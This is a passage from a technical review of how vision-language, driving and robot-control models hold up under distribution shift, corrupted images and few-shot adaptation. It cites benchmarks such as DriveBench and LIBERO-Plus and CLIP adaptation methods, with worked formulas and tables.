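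The two general models also made different kinds of error. GPT-5 classified 33.5% of malignant growths as benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini. Gemini classified 19.6% of benign growths as malignant, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5. Missing a cancer and wrongly diagnosing one have very different consequences for a patient, so a single accuracy figure would hide an important difference between the models. The three models' scores for naming the organ, on a scale from 0 to 1, also varied by tissue, from 0.80 to 0.90 on skin but only 0.33 to 0.43 on soft tissue.

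*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice that models give in simulated consultations where a patient shares a photograph of their skin. Language models graded the advice, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight models tested, with 3.61 out of 5. The accuracy grade depends mainly on how well a model describes the skin, not on whether it names the right condition, so these scores cannot be compared with those on HAM10000. Across the eight models, safety scores were 0.27 points lower for malignant conditions and 0.27 points lower for rare ones.

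### Unfamiliar images with a familiar task

Unfamiliar kinds of image are less of a problem if the task needs no specialist knowledge. Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, used Qwen3-VL to separate tissue from the empty background on slides of kidney transplants. Specialist tools for this task learn mostly from slides with the standard pink and purple stain, and may fail on rarer ones. Jain and colleagues argue that telling tissue from background is ordinary visual recognition, which a general model can do for any stain.

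They measured the overlap between the area that a model marks, A, and the correct area, B, with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On 25 slides with a rarer stain, Elastica van Gieson, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.853 and the best specialised tool scored 0.793. On another rare stain, Jones silver, Qwen3-VL scored 0.858 against 0.775, but the difference was not statistically significant. A specialised tool did slightly better on the standard stain, scoring 0.870 against Qwen3-VL's 0.843. The general model thus performed more evenly across stains, and it did so without any labelled slides.

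### Examples in the prompt

A user can also show a model what the classes look like by putting labelled images in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tried it with up to eight examples on simplified tasks, apparently with two classes each. Eight examples from the same source as the test images raised GPT-4V's accuracy on skin photographs from 53.9% to 74.2% and Gemini's from 54.0% to 72.2%. Examples did not improve either model's results on molecules, or Gemini's on tumours.

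These gains fit the idea that the model fails to connect images with their names, but examples also show it how to answer and how varied the images are. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy on some datasets rose when they put up to 50 unlabelled questions into a single request. They attribute this partly to the model seeing more of the domain and its classes. If unlabelled images help, a failure to connect images with names cannot fully explain the model's difficulty.

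More examples usually helped in one study. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on EuroSAT rose by about 21 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of examples, reaching 74.2%. GPT-4o often got worse with a few examples before it improved with many. The open models tested, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit.

Examples can help even when they come from a different domain than the test images. With eight examples from a different domain, such as another set of camera locations, GPT-4V gained 28.8 points on iWildCam, compared with 36.6 for examples from the same domain. Differences between the mix of labels in the examples and in the test images did more harm. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the eight examples came from each class while keeping the test images balanced. With a 7:1 split, Gemini's accuracy on one chest X-ray dataset fell from 82.8% to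 69.9%, below the 74.0% it scored without examples.

This is what one would expect if a model takes the examples as evidence of how common each class is. Suppose an image by itself favours "normal" over "tumour" by 3 to 1, but seven of the eight examples show tumours. A model that treats 7 to 1 as the prior odds of a tumour gets final odds of

$$\frac{7}{1}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{7}{3},$$

or a 70% probability of a tumour. That would be reasonable in a clinic where seven patients in eight have one, but it is wrong if only half do.

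Examples can also introduce a spurious correlation. Zhang and colleagues paired each class with a different domain in the examples and reversed the pairing in the test. The examples might show dogs only in sketches and cats only in photographs, while the test contains photographed dogs and sketched cats. Two such examples lowered GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured digits from 89.6% to 49.0%, although it recovered to 80.3% with eight. Eight misleading examples raised Gemini's accuracy on the same digits from 46.9% to 58.3%. The effect is too erratic to predict for a given set of examples, but a few badly chosen ones can make a model less accurate than it would be with none.

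### Choosing the examples

*Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for automatically choosing labelled examples to put in Gemini's prompt. A simple approach is to retrieve the labelled images whose CLIP vectors are closest to the test image's, but these may match it in colour or staining instead of tissue type if CLIP hardly distinguishes tumours from normal tissue. Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tune the encoder on labelled images from other hospitals before retrieving the nearest images. They train it to predict the class and add a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that each matching pair consists of two images of the same class, possibly from different hospitals. This moves the vectors of tumours from different hospitals closer together and away from those of normal tissue. The table shows accuracy in per cent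 with one example.

| How the example was chosen | Camelyon17 | Lung infections | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.2 | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| At random | 53.9 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| Nearest by CLIP vector | 59.9 | 51.7 | 28.7 |
| Nearest after fine-tuning | 62.8 | 54.2 | 40.9 |

With seven examples, the method raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 34.2 points over Gemini without examples. But the fine-tuned encoder, used alone as a classifier, gained 32.4 points, so Gemini may have added little beyond reading the labels of the retrieved images. If each example independently had a 70% chance of belonging to the same class as the test image, the majority label of seven would be correct 87% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the full method. This comparison is rough because the retrieved examples are not independent. On HAM10000, the full method gained 16.9 points and the encoder alone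 gained 12.3, so Gemini may have contributed more there.

Zhou and colleagues also estimate how much a perfectly chosen example could improve accuracy. They tried 50 different single examples with each of 77 images from one hospital. Gemini answered correctly for 54.5% of the images without an example, and for 94.8% with at least one of the 50. The second figure is very weak evidence of how much good examples could help, because a model that guessed at random between two answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 attempts. Their main tests also used only 450 samples per dataset.

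### Measuring the loss with information theory

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to put a mathematical limit on how much a model can lose when its inputs change. They start from mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model's answers have high mutual information with its queries if different queries reliably lead to different answers. Some fields have less varied answers than others, so Oh and colleagues subtract the mutual information between the queries X and the correct answers Y. The result is the effective mutual information of the model's answers Ŷ:

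$$\text{EMI}=I(X;\hat Y)-I(X;Y)$$

Suppose the model's answers have a mutual information of 2.0 with general questions and 1.0 with medical ones, while the correct answers have 2.2 and 1.1. The EMI is then −0.2 on general questions and −0.1 on medical ones, so the model is closer to the correct level on medicine, although mutual information alone would make it seem half as good there.

EMI reflects how strongly a model's answers depend on the images, not directly whether they are correct. A model that called every tumour normal and every normal slide a tumour would therefore have the same EMI as a perfect model. Oh and colleagues prove a link between EMI and a measure of how much a judge prefers the model's answers, but only for models whose answer probabilities are close to the correct ones.

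Their main result bounds the fall in EMI between the familiar data P and the new data Q:

$$\text{EMI}_P-\text{EMI}_Q\;\le\;\hat H\left(\sqrt{D(P_v,Q_v)}+\sqrt{D(P_t,Q_t)}\right)+8\,(\delta_P+\delta_Q)^{1/4}$$

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions with no overlap. The subscripts v and t stand for the images and the texts. Ĥ is the highest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer for any query, and the two δ terms limit how far the overall mix of the model's answers differs from the mix of correct ones. The loss cannot exceed a multiple of the shift in the images plus the shift in the texts, with an allowance for the model's existing errors. This allowance can be large even when the δ terms are small. If they add up to 0.0001, it is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8.

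This version of the bound also assumes that each question still comes with the same mix of images, each image with the same mix of questions, and each query with the same correct answer. The first two assumptions together usually mean that the overall mix of images cannot change. The exception is data made of separate groups, such as scans with medical questions and holiday photographs with everyday ones, where only the sizes of the groups change. Blurring the images while keeping the questions breaks the first assumption, because each question now comes with different images. Oh and colleagues prove a longer bound for such cases, with extra terms for changes in how images and questions are paired and in the correct answers, but they tested the shorter one.

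The tests exposed four LLaVA models to 34 artificial shifts, such as blur and typing errors, and 27 natural ones, such as less familiar images and translated questions. Larger shifts generally lowered performance more, and shifting both image and text did more harm than shifting one. The estimated bound accounted for about 56% of the variation in the estimated fall in EMI for artificial shifts (a correlation of 0.75) and 32% for natural ones (0.57). EMI had a rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.79 with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

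These correlations show that the bound tends to rise with the loss, but not that the two are close in value. A developer could still use a simpler version of the bound that leaves out the δ terms, because it needs only the images and questions, not the correct answers. This version correlated moderately with the loss, which might be enough to decide which of several new collections to test first.

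## How do noise and unfamiliar scenes affect vehicles and robots?

When a model steers a car or moves a robot arm, misreading an image can cause a wrong movement before anyone can check it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model doesn't control a real car or robot. Some researchers ask models questions about recorded drives, and some compare a model's planned path with the one the driver took. Others run robot models in simulation, where each movement changes what the robot's camera shows next.

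### Questions about recorded drives

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on a new benchmark, DriveBench. They built it from 200 moments in nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with cameras and lidar, and 1,261 questions about what other road users are doing and how the car should respond. They then added 15 synthetic corruptions, including fog, lens splashes and failed cameras, which brought the total to 19,200 images and 20,498 questions.

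Corruption barely changed most scores. GPT-4o's answers to planning questions scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. But people's scores on questions about how the car would steer and accelerate fell from 69.5 with clean images to 54.1 with corrupted ones. The table shows accuracy on three-option questions about how a nearby object is moving.

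| | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the models often give plausible answers from general knowledge and clues in the question. Each question states which camera shows the object and where it is in the picture, and an object near the centre of the front view is probably driving ahead. But the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL-72B fell by 20 points or more, so they did use the images. GPT-4o got only 25.5% of the four-option steering questions right with clean images, about what guessing would give, so degrading the images could hardly lower its score.

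Mentioning the problem in the question, such as a camera crash, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points for dark images and for failed cameras. Some models then replied that they could not determine the answer, which lowered their scores. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead pairs each question with a version that lacks the necessary visual evidence, so it can test whether a model declines to answer when it should.

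Some newer models don't show this flat response to corruption. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, on four sets of driving questions. The effect of corruption on accuracy and confidence varied with the model, the questions and the camera set-up.

Another approach is to change the weather in a photograph and see whether a model's answers change. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added synthetic fog, rain and snow to clear scenes and asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models changed their answers in 13% to 39% of the pairs of clear and altered scenes. Gangisetty and colleagues see these low rates as a sign of weak visual grounding. However, fog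 doesn't affect the right answer to every question, so the rates don't show how many answers should have changed. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was less accurate on the weather questions than LLaVA-OneVision (66.7% compared with 78.3%).

### From images to a driving path

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path, by applying synthetic noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenarios. The model receives several camera views and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation (for example, that it should slow down because the car ahead is braking) and predicts 64 points along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds.

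With clean images, the planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded one. Dense fog raised this error to 2.09 metres and the strongest noise to 2.30. For comparison, continuing in a straight line at constant speed gave an error of 6.32 metres.

Some individual plans changed more than these averages. The strongest noise changed the wording of the explanation in 52.7% of cases. Across all corruptions, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. These figures seem to combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path, because paths that are each about 2 metres from the recorded one cannot be 20 metres apart on average. If each figure is the square root of the summed squared shifts, dividing by √64 gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not.

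Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using changed explanations as a warning signal. In real fog, though, a car has no clear image of the same scene for comparison. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The model picks its words partly at random, and even with a fixed random seed, a tiny difference in the image can change which word it picks. The weakest noise changed 18.1% of the explanations but had almost no effect on the path error.

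This test compares planned paths with recorded drives, so the car never follows the path the model plans. On a road, a small error would change the car's position and therefore its next images. Errors could then build up, or the model could correct them, but this test cannot show which would happen.

### How a robot model turns images into movements

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, passes the images through two encoders and a projector into a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each movement consists of seven numbers, three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token, so the language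 model can generate a movement the same way it generates a short piece of text. After the robot moves, the cameras take new images and the model generates the next movement, until the task ends.

Later models produce movements differently. OpenVLA-OFT predicts several steps at once as continuous numbers, and π0 has a smaller network just for actions. All of them learn from demonstrations that pair each image with the movement that was right for that camera and starting position.

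This makes a moved camera a problem. Suppose a can stands 20 cm from the centre of the table, and the camera circles the table by 15 degrees. A model that interprets the new image as if the camera had not moved will misplace the can by

$$2 \times 20\ \text{cm} \times \sin(7.5^\circ) \approx 5\ \text{cm},$$

which may be enough for the gripper to miss it.

### Which changes make robots fail?

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured such failures by changing one of seven factors at a time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten models they tested and the average of all ten.

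| Changed factor | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 28.5 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting position | 30.5 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 60.9 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
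| Background | 67.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and as much as 75 degrees around the scene. They moved only the external camera, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did so much better with a second camera on the robot's wrist. However, a wrist camera does not guarantee success, and π0 also uses several camera images.

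The layout results suggest that the models partly memorise where objects are. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on several models, including π0, but moving the target object lowered their success considerably.

Two changes together consistently lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot control model, more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if a model keeps 60% of its usual successes when the camera is moved and 80% when noise is added, it would keep 48% under both changes if their effects were independent. Testing one factor at a time therefore probably understates the difficulty of a real kitchen or workshop.

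### Did the robots follow the instruction?

The small losses from rewording could mean that the models understand language well or that they ignore it. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on a group of tasks that involve picking up a particular object, and fell markedly only on long tasks with several steps.

They also changed the target to another object in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. These robot models relied on the image and neglected the text, the opposite of what many multimodal language models do. This is probably because the scene alone reveals the task in much of the training data, so the model can learn the tasks with little use of the words.

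### More varied training and newer models

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and extra objects. They tested it on the final LIBERO-Plus set of 10,030 task variants, which excludes variants that most models could solve. The table compares their model with two from 2026. ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates, had no training on LIBERO-Plus data. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

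| Model | Camera | Starting position | Wording | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, before extra training | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, after extra training | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

Training on varied data helped most where the data resembled the test. Success with moved cameras rose by 37 points after training on camera angles that differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The extra data contained no new starting positions, and success on tests that changed the starting position rose by less than 9 points. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules allow training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so the retrained model is not directly comparable with models that follow the rules.

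Models can also improve without training on the changes used in the test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a model trained jointly on several robot benchmarks was about as robust as one trained only on LIBERO, and sometimes slightly more so. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a model that expresses movements relative to the current observation instead of in fixed room coordinates. The model succeeded in 69.7% of tasks with a moved camera and 66.0% of tasks with a new starting position.

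Camera position remains a weak point. One model's score in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. Small differences in the overall scores are uncertain. ΔWAM leads π0.5, a successor to π0, by 2.1 points, but the two papers' overall scores for π0.5 differ by 1.1 points.

A model that ignores the words of its instructions will also score well when they are reworded, so high scores on this test do not show that the newer models follow instructions. *APT* (2026) treats its model's good results on wording and layout as evidence of reliable instruction following. Repeating the test with a changed target would give much stronger evidence.

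### Which sensor's failure costs a vehicle most?

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with lidar to detect objects in three dimensions, and losing lidar usually does the most harm. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023) removed some of the horizontal layers that make up each lidar scan in nuScenes. The scores below are mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The scores for intact lidar were calculated from the reported percentage losses.

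| Lidar layers left | Fusion by convolution | Fusion by transformer | Camera-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 54 | about 59 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 42.1 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 29.8 |

With only one lidar layer left, both fusion models did much worse than the camera-only model, even though their cameras still worked. Like the fusion models that lost their text or images, they depended too heavily on one input. The transformer model did better than the other fusion model when the lidar was intact, but worse when it was degraded.

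Lidar matters so much because it measures distance directly, while a camera-based model has to estimate it from the image. On KITTI, another collection of recorded drives, a camera-only model scored 52.8 for drawing boxes around objects in the image but 3.5 for placing them in three dimensions. Losing the cameras should harm a well-designed system less than losing lidar, since a lidar-only model in the nuScenes test scored about 40 with intact scans.

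*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) proposes that a system with one failed sensor should, at minimum, do as well as a model built for the other sensor alone. This is a reasonable standard, but the fusion methods the paper tested could not meet it when lidar malfunctioned.

Synthetic weather can be much less harmful. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost an average of 6.7 points of mean average precision across the corruptions in nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes, but under 3 points in simulated bad weather. The average also covers lost data and misaligned sensors. Misalignment is harmful because the system matches each lidar point to the wrong part of the image. If one sensor lags by 0.1 seconds, a car approaching at 15 metres per second appears 1.5 metres from its true position.

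### How well do simulated conditions match real ones?

Researchers use synthetic corruption partly because it lets them compare the same scene with and without a fault. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark of camera and lidar corruptions, also notes that specialised datasets cover few scenarios and differ from standard ones in other ways. But in real fog the same droplets affect both sensors, while simulations may model each sensor separately. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), for example, corrupts camera images with image-editing libraries and lidar data with separate weather models. A "hard" fog setting may therefore not represent the same fog density for both sensors.

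The study by Gangisetty and colleagues also includes photographs taken in real weather. Five of the six models were 6 to 13 points less accurate on rainy scenes than on clear daytime ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of rain itself, because the study had only 26 rainy and 24 clear photographs, and they showed different places. All six models did better at night than on clear days, probably because the cautious answer, such as turning on the headlights, is more often right at night.

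The LIBERO-Plus results cannot be converted into failure rates for a physical robot arm, because the simulation's blur and fog are image filters and its objects obey simplified physics. Unlike the driving tests, though, the simulation does include the effect of each movement on the next image. A laboratory could check the most important result fairly easily by moving a real camera by measured angles and repeating the same tasks.

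## How much can a multimodal model learn from a few examples?

A factory with a new kind of defect may have only one or two photographs of it. CLIP-type models can learn a useful amount from so few images, mainly because they already connect images with words. On 11 standard image datasets, a classifier that started from CLIP's text embeddings of the class names did about as well with four labelled images per class as one that started from random weights did with 16. For images unlike those common on the web, one example per class can raise accuracy by 20 percentage points or lower it.

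### When does a second modality save examples?

An additional input can improve predictions if it contains information about the answer, but it also gives the model more to learn. Linear regression shows this trade-off exactly. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from d normally distributed features and learns from n labelled examples, and the features leave a variance of σ² unexplained. Its expected squared error on new data is

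$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

Suppose the first input has five features and leaves an unexplained variance of 1. A second input adds ten features and halves that variance to 0.5. With 200 examples, the error is 1.03 for the first input alone and 0.54 for both. With 20 examples, it is 1.36 for the first input and 2.38 for both, so adding the second input increases the error even though that input is informative. The two models have equal error at 26 examples. If the ten new features were useless, they would only add parameters to overfit, and the error for both inputs with 20 examples would rise to 4.75.

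Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*. With enough labelled data, a model trained on more modalities has a lower error than one trained on a subset of them, if the extra modalities give it a better internal representation. Their bound also includes a penalty for the larger model's complexity. This penalty shrinks as examples are added, so the guarantee is weakest when there are few.

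A second modality can help with far fewer labelled examples if the model learns how the modalities are linked before it sees any labels. *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (Lu, 2023) analyses a model that first learns to predict one modality from the other, using unlabelled pairs, and then uses the labelled examples only for the task itself. The guaranteed error can be smaller than for a single modality by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labelled examples. This requires a learnable connection between the modalities, which must still differ enough for the second to make the task easier. The result is a comparison of guarantees, so it does not predict how many fewer examples a particular model will need. In the regression example, if unlabelled pairs had already shown that only one combination of the ten new features matters, the model would have six features instead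 of 15. Its error with 20 examples would then be 0.73, compared with 1.36 for the first input alone.

CLIP's training on captioned images resembles this first stage. The clearest evidence that it reduces the need for labelled images comes from *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* by Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023). They trained the same linear classifier on the same images, starting its weights either at random values or at CLIP's vectors for the class names. With one example per class, accuracy was 30.4% from the random start and 61.3% from the class names. Zero-shot CLIP, which uses no labelled images, scored 57.7%. The classifier with the random start needed between four and eight examples per class to match that. The benefit depends on how well CLIP can already match the class names to images. It would presumably be small for the official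 road sign categories, which zero-shot CLIP rarely recognised.

### Five ways to use the examples

In zero-shot classification, class c gets the score v·t_c/τ, where v is the image vector, t_c is the vector of the class name and τ is the temperature. Few-shot methods change different parts of this calculation.

A linear classifier replaces each t_c with a vector w_c learned from the examples and leaves both encoders unchanged. With 100 classes and 512 numbers per vector, it has to learn 51,200 numbers, from only 100 images if each class has one example. Many different classifiers fit so few images perfectly, so the one that training finds depends heavily on the starting point.

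CoOp was the first well-known form of prompt learning for CLIP, the approach that tolerated wrong labels better than a linear classifier. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, write its text input as

$$[U]_0,\dots,[U]_k\,[\text{class}]_c\,[U]_{k+1},\dots,[U]_m$$

The trained vectors U replace prompt words such as "a photo of a". If all classes share 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp trains only 8,192 numbers. However, each training step has to backpropagate through the text encoder, so CoOp is slower to train than a linear classifier and can't be used with a model whose weights are private.

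Tip-Adapter needs no training at all. It stores the vector x_i of each example with its label y_i, and lets examples that resemble the new image vote for their class:

$$s_c=\frac{v\cdot t_c}{\tau}+\alpha\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}e^{-\beta(1-v\cdot x_i)}$$

The sharpness β controls how quickly a vote weakens as similarity falls. With β = 5.5, a stored example at similarity 0.9 has a weight of e^(−0.55) ≈ 0.58, and one at similarity 0.6 has a weight of e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11. The factor α sets how much the votes count relative to the class names.

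Suppose the image is the Japanese stop sign. Using the class names alone, CLIP scores it 25 for "stop sign" and 26 for "give-way sign". The model has stored one example of each, and the new image has a similarity of 0.9 to the stop sign and 0.6 to the give-way sign. With α = 1, the totals are 25.58 for "stop sign" and 26.11 for "give-way sign", so the model still answers "give-way sign". With α = 3, they are 26.73 and 26.33, and it answers correctly. The right value of α is not obvious in advance, which is a serious weakness. A second version of Tip-Adapter also trains the stored vectors.

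Low-rank updates change the encoders themselves, but only slightly. They keep a weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. If W is 512 × 512, it contains 262,144 numbers, while rank-2 matrices B and A contain 2,048 in total. CLIP-LoRA applies such updates to the encoders' attention layers, so unlike the other methods, it can change which details of an image the image vector captures.

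Cross-modal learning treats each class name as one more labelled example. It trains a classifier on image vectors and text vectors together:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)-\sum_c\log p(c\mid t_c)$$

Adding each class's name as a training example doubles the training set when there is only one photograph per class. A single photograph of a dog on a sofa fits "dog" and "sofa" equally well, and the name identifies which is meant.

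### Accuracy with one to 16 examples

The table gives average accuracy in per cent across the 11 datasets, which include photographs of pets, cars, food, textures and human actions. All methods use CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, who developed CLAP, took CoOp's results from earlier work and ran the other methods with the same settings for every dataset.

| Method | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
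|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, random start | 30.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 67.5 |
| Linear classifier, started from class names | 61.3 | 64.9 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 74.4 |
| CoOp | 59.6 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| Tip-Adapter | 58.9 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| Tip-Adapter with training | 60.3 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Cross-modal linear classifier | 62.2 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
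| CLAP | 62.8 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 74.6 |

CLIP reaches 57.7% without any examples. The first example adds at most five points, and each doubling after that adds about three. Treating class names as examples helps most when there is only one image per class. With two or more images, initializing the classifier from the names works slightly better.

The new results are averages over three random seeds, but the comparison does not report how much they varied between seeds. Small differences, such as the 0.2 points between the two best methods with 16 examples, are therefore uncertain. A user also has only one set of examples, which may be better or worse than average.

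Linear classifiers had a poor reputation for few-shot learning before this study, in large part because of how researchers trained them. Earlier versions started from random weights and usually did not scale the class vectors to length 1, use CLIP's own temperature, or add altered copies of the training images. With four examples per class, leaving out the scaling lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, leaving out the temperature by 8.0 and leaving out the altered copies by 2.5.

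### Settings tuned on labels that users lack

Tip-Adapter's weak results in the table are partly due to its fixed settings. It scored 75.1% with 16 training images per class and four more for choosing the settings. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Tip-Adapter chose α and β on the test set, and that many later studies used extra labelled images that a real few-shot user would not have.

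Such settings do not carry over well from one task to another. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found the best settings for several methods on each dataset, then used those settings on the other datasets. In the worst case, a method did 21% worse than the linear classifier that started from class names, which used the same settings everywhere.

CLAP improves on that classifier by discouraging it from moving too far from the class names. Leaving out some technical detail, it minimises

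$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_c\lambda_c\lVert t_c-w_c\rVert^2$$

Here M is the number of examples. The penalty λ_c is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP assigns to class c, taken over that class's examples. If CLIP already gives photographs of beagles a 90% probability of being beagles, the penalty is 0.9 and the class vector stays near the text embedding of the word. If CLIP gives photographs of an obscure aircraft a 5% probability of being that aircraft, the penalty is 0.05 and the vector can move almost freely. CLAP computes the penalty from the examples, so it needs no validation images. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) offers a simpler rule for its own method, which trains the last layer of the image encoder. It sets the penalty to one divided by the number of examples per class and reports about the same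 accuracy as with a value found by search.

Extra labelled images for choosing settings are still useful, but a fair comparison must let simpler methods train on them. With two images per class, a cross-modal method trained part of the encoder on one, used the other to choose its settings, and reached 64.7%, while CLAP trained on both and reached 66.1%. With 20 images per class, the cross-modal method kept four for choosing settings and reached 77.1%, compared with 75.1% for CLAP. Choosing settings this way therefore helps when examples are fairly plentiful.

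### Can better tuning rescue a simple method?

Li and colleagues tested whether careful tuning could make up for the limits of methods that mix text with stored images. In the simplest such method, the vector for class c is a blend of the class name t_c and the average $\bar{x}_c$ of its K example images:

$$p_c=\lambda\,\bar{x}_c+(1-\lambda)\,t_c$$

This resembles combining two instruments. The text vector has a systematic error, because it is some distance g from the true average image of the class. The average of the examples has no such bias, but it varies from one random draw to another, with a variance of s²/K if single images have a variance of s². The ratio that brings the blend closest to the true average is

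$$\lambda=\frac{g^2}{g^2+s^2/K}$$

If g² = 1 and s² = 0.5, λ is 0.67 with one example and 0.97 with 16, so the classifier relies more on the images as their number grows. In tests on ten datasets with five encoders, the formula's classifier was on average 8.5 points less accurate than one whose ratio was tuned on the test labels, and no better than zero-shot CLIP. The formula gave an average ratio of 0.96, while the best one was 0.33.

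The formula goes wrong partly because it overestimates the error of the text. Text vectors and image vectors lie in different regions of CLIP's shared space, and about 78% of the squared distance between them is a shift that is the same for every class. Adding the same vector to every class changes all the scores by the same amount, so it hardly affects which class the model picks, but the formula counts the whole shift as an error. The researchers estimate that this mistake accounts for only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

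The formula also gave nearly the same wrong answer for each random draw of examples, so stable results across draws do not show that a setting is right. Across five draws, the standard deviation of a class's ratio was typically 0.024 with two examples per class and 0.0008 with 16.

A better way to choose the ratio is to classify each example with a blend that leaves that example out, and pick the ratio that gets the most examples right. This needs at least two examples per class, and its accuracy came within 0.9 points of tuning on the test labels. But even a blend tuned on the test labels was less accurate than two linear classifiers that used only the examples, by 1.9 points for CLAP (95% interval 0.9 to 3.0) and 1.5 for LP++ (0.3 to 2.6). A blend can only place each class on the line between its name and its average image, a limit that linear classifiers don't have.

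The intervals show how much results vary between datasets, not between different draws of examples. The researchers built the tested blends themselves, so the result shows a limit of this kind of method but does not rank the published systems. CLAP's advantage probably does not come from extra training images, since none of the methods in this comparison used altered copies of images.

### Classes without examples

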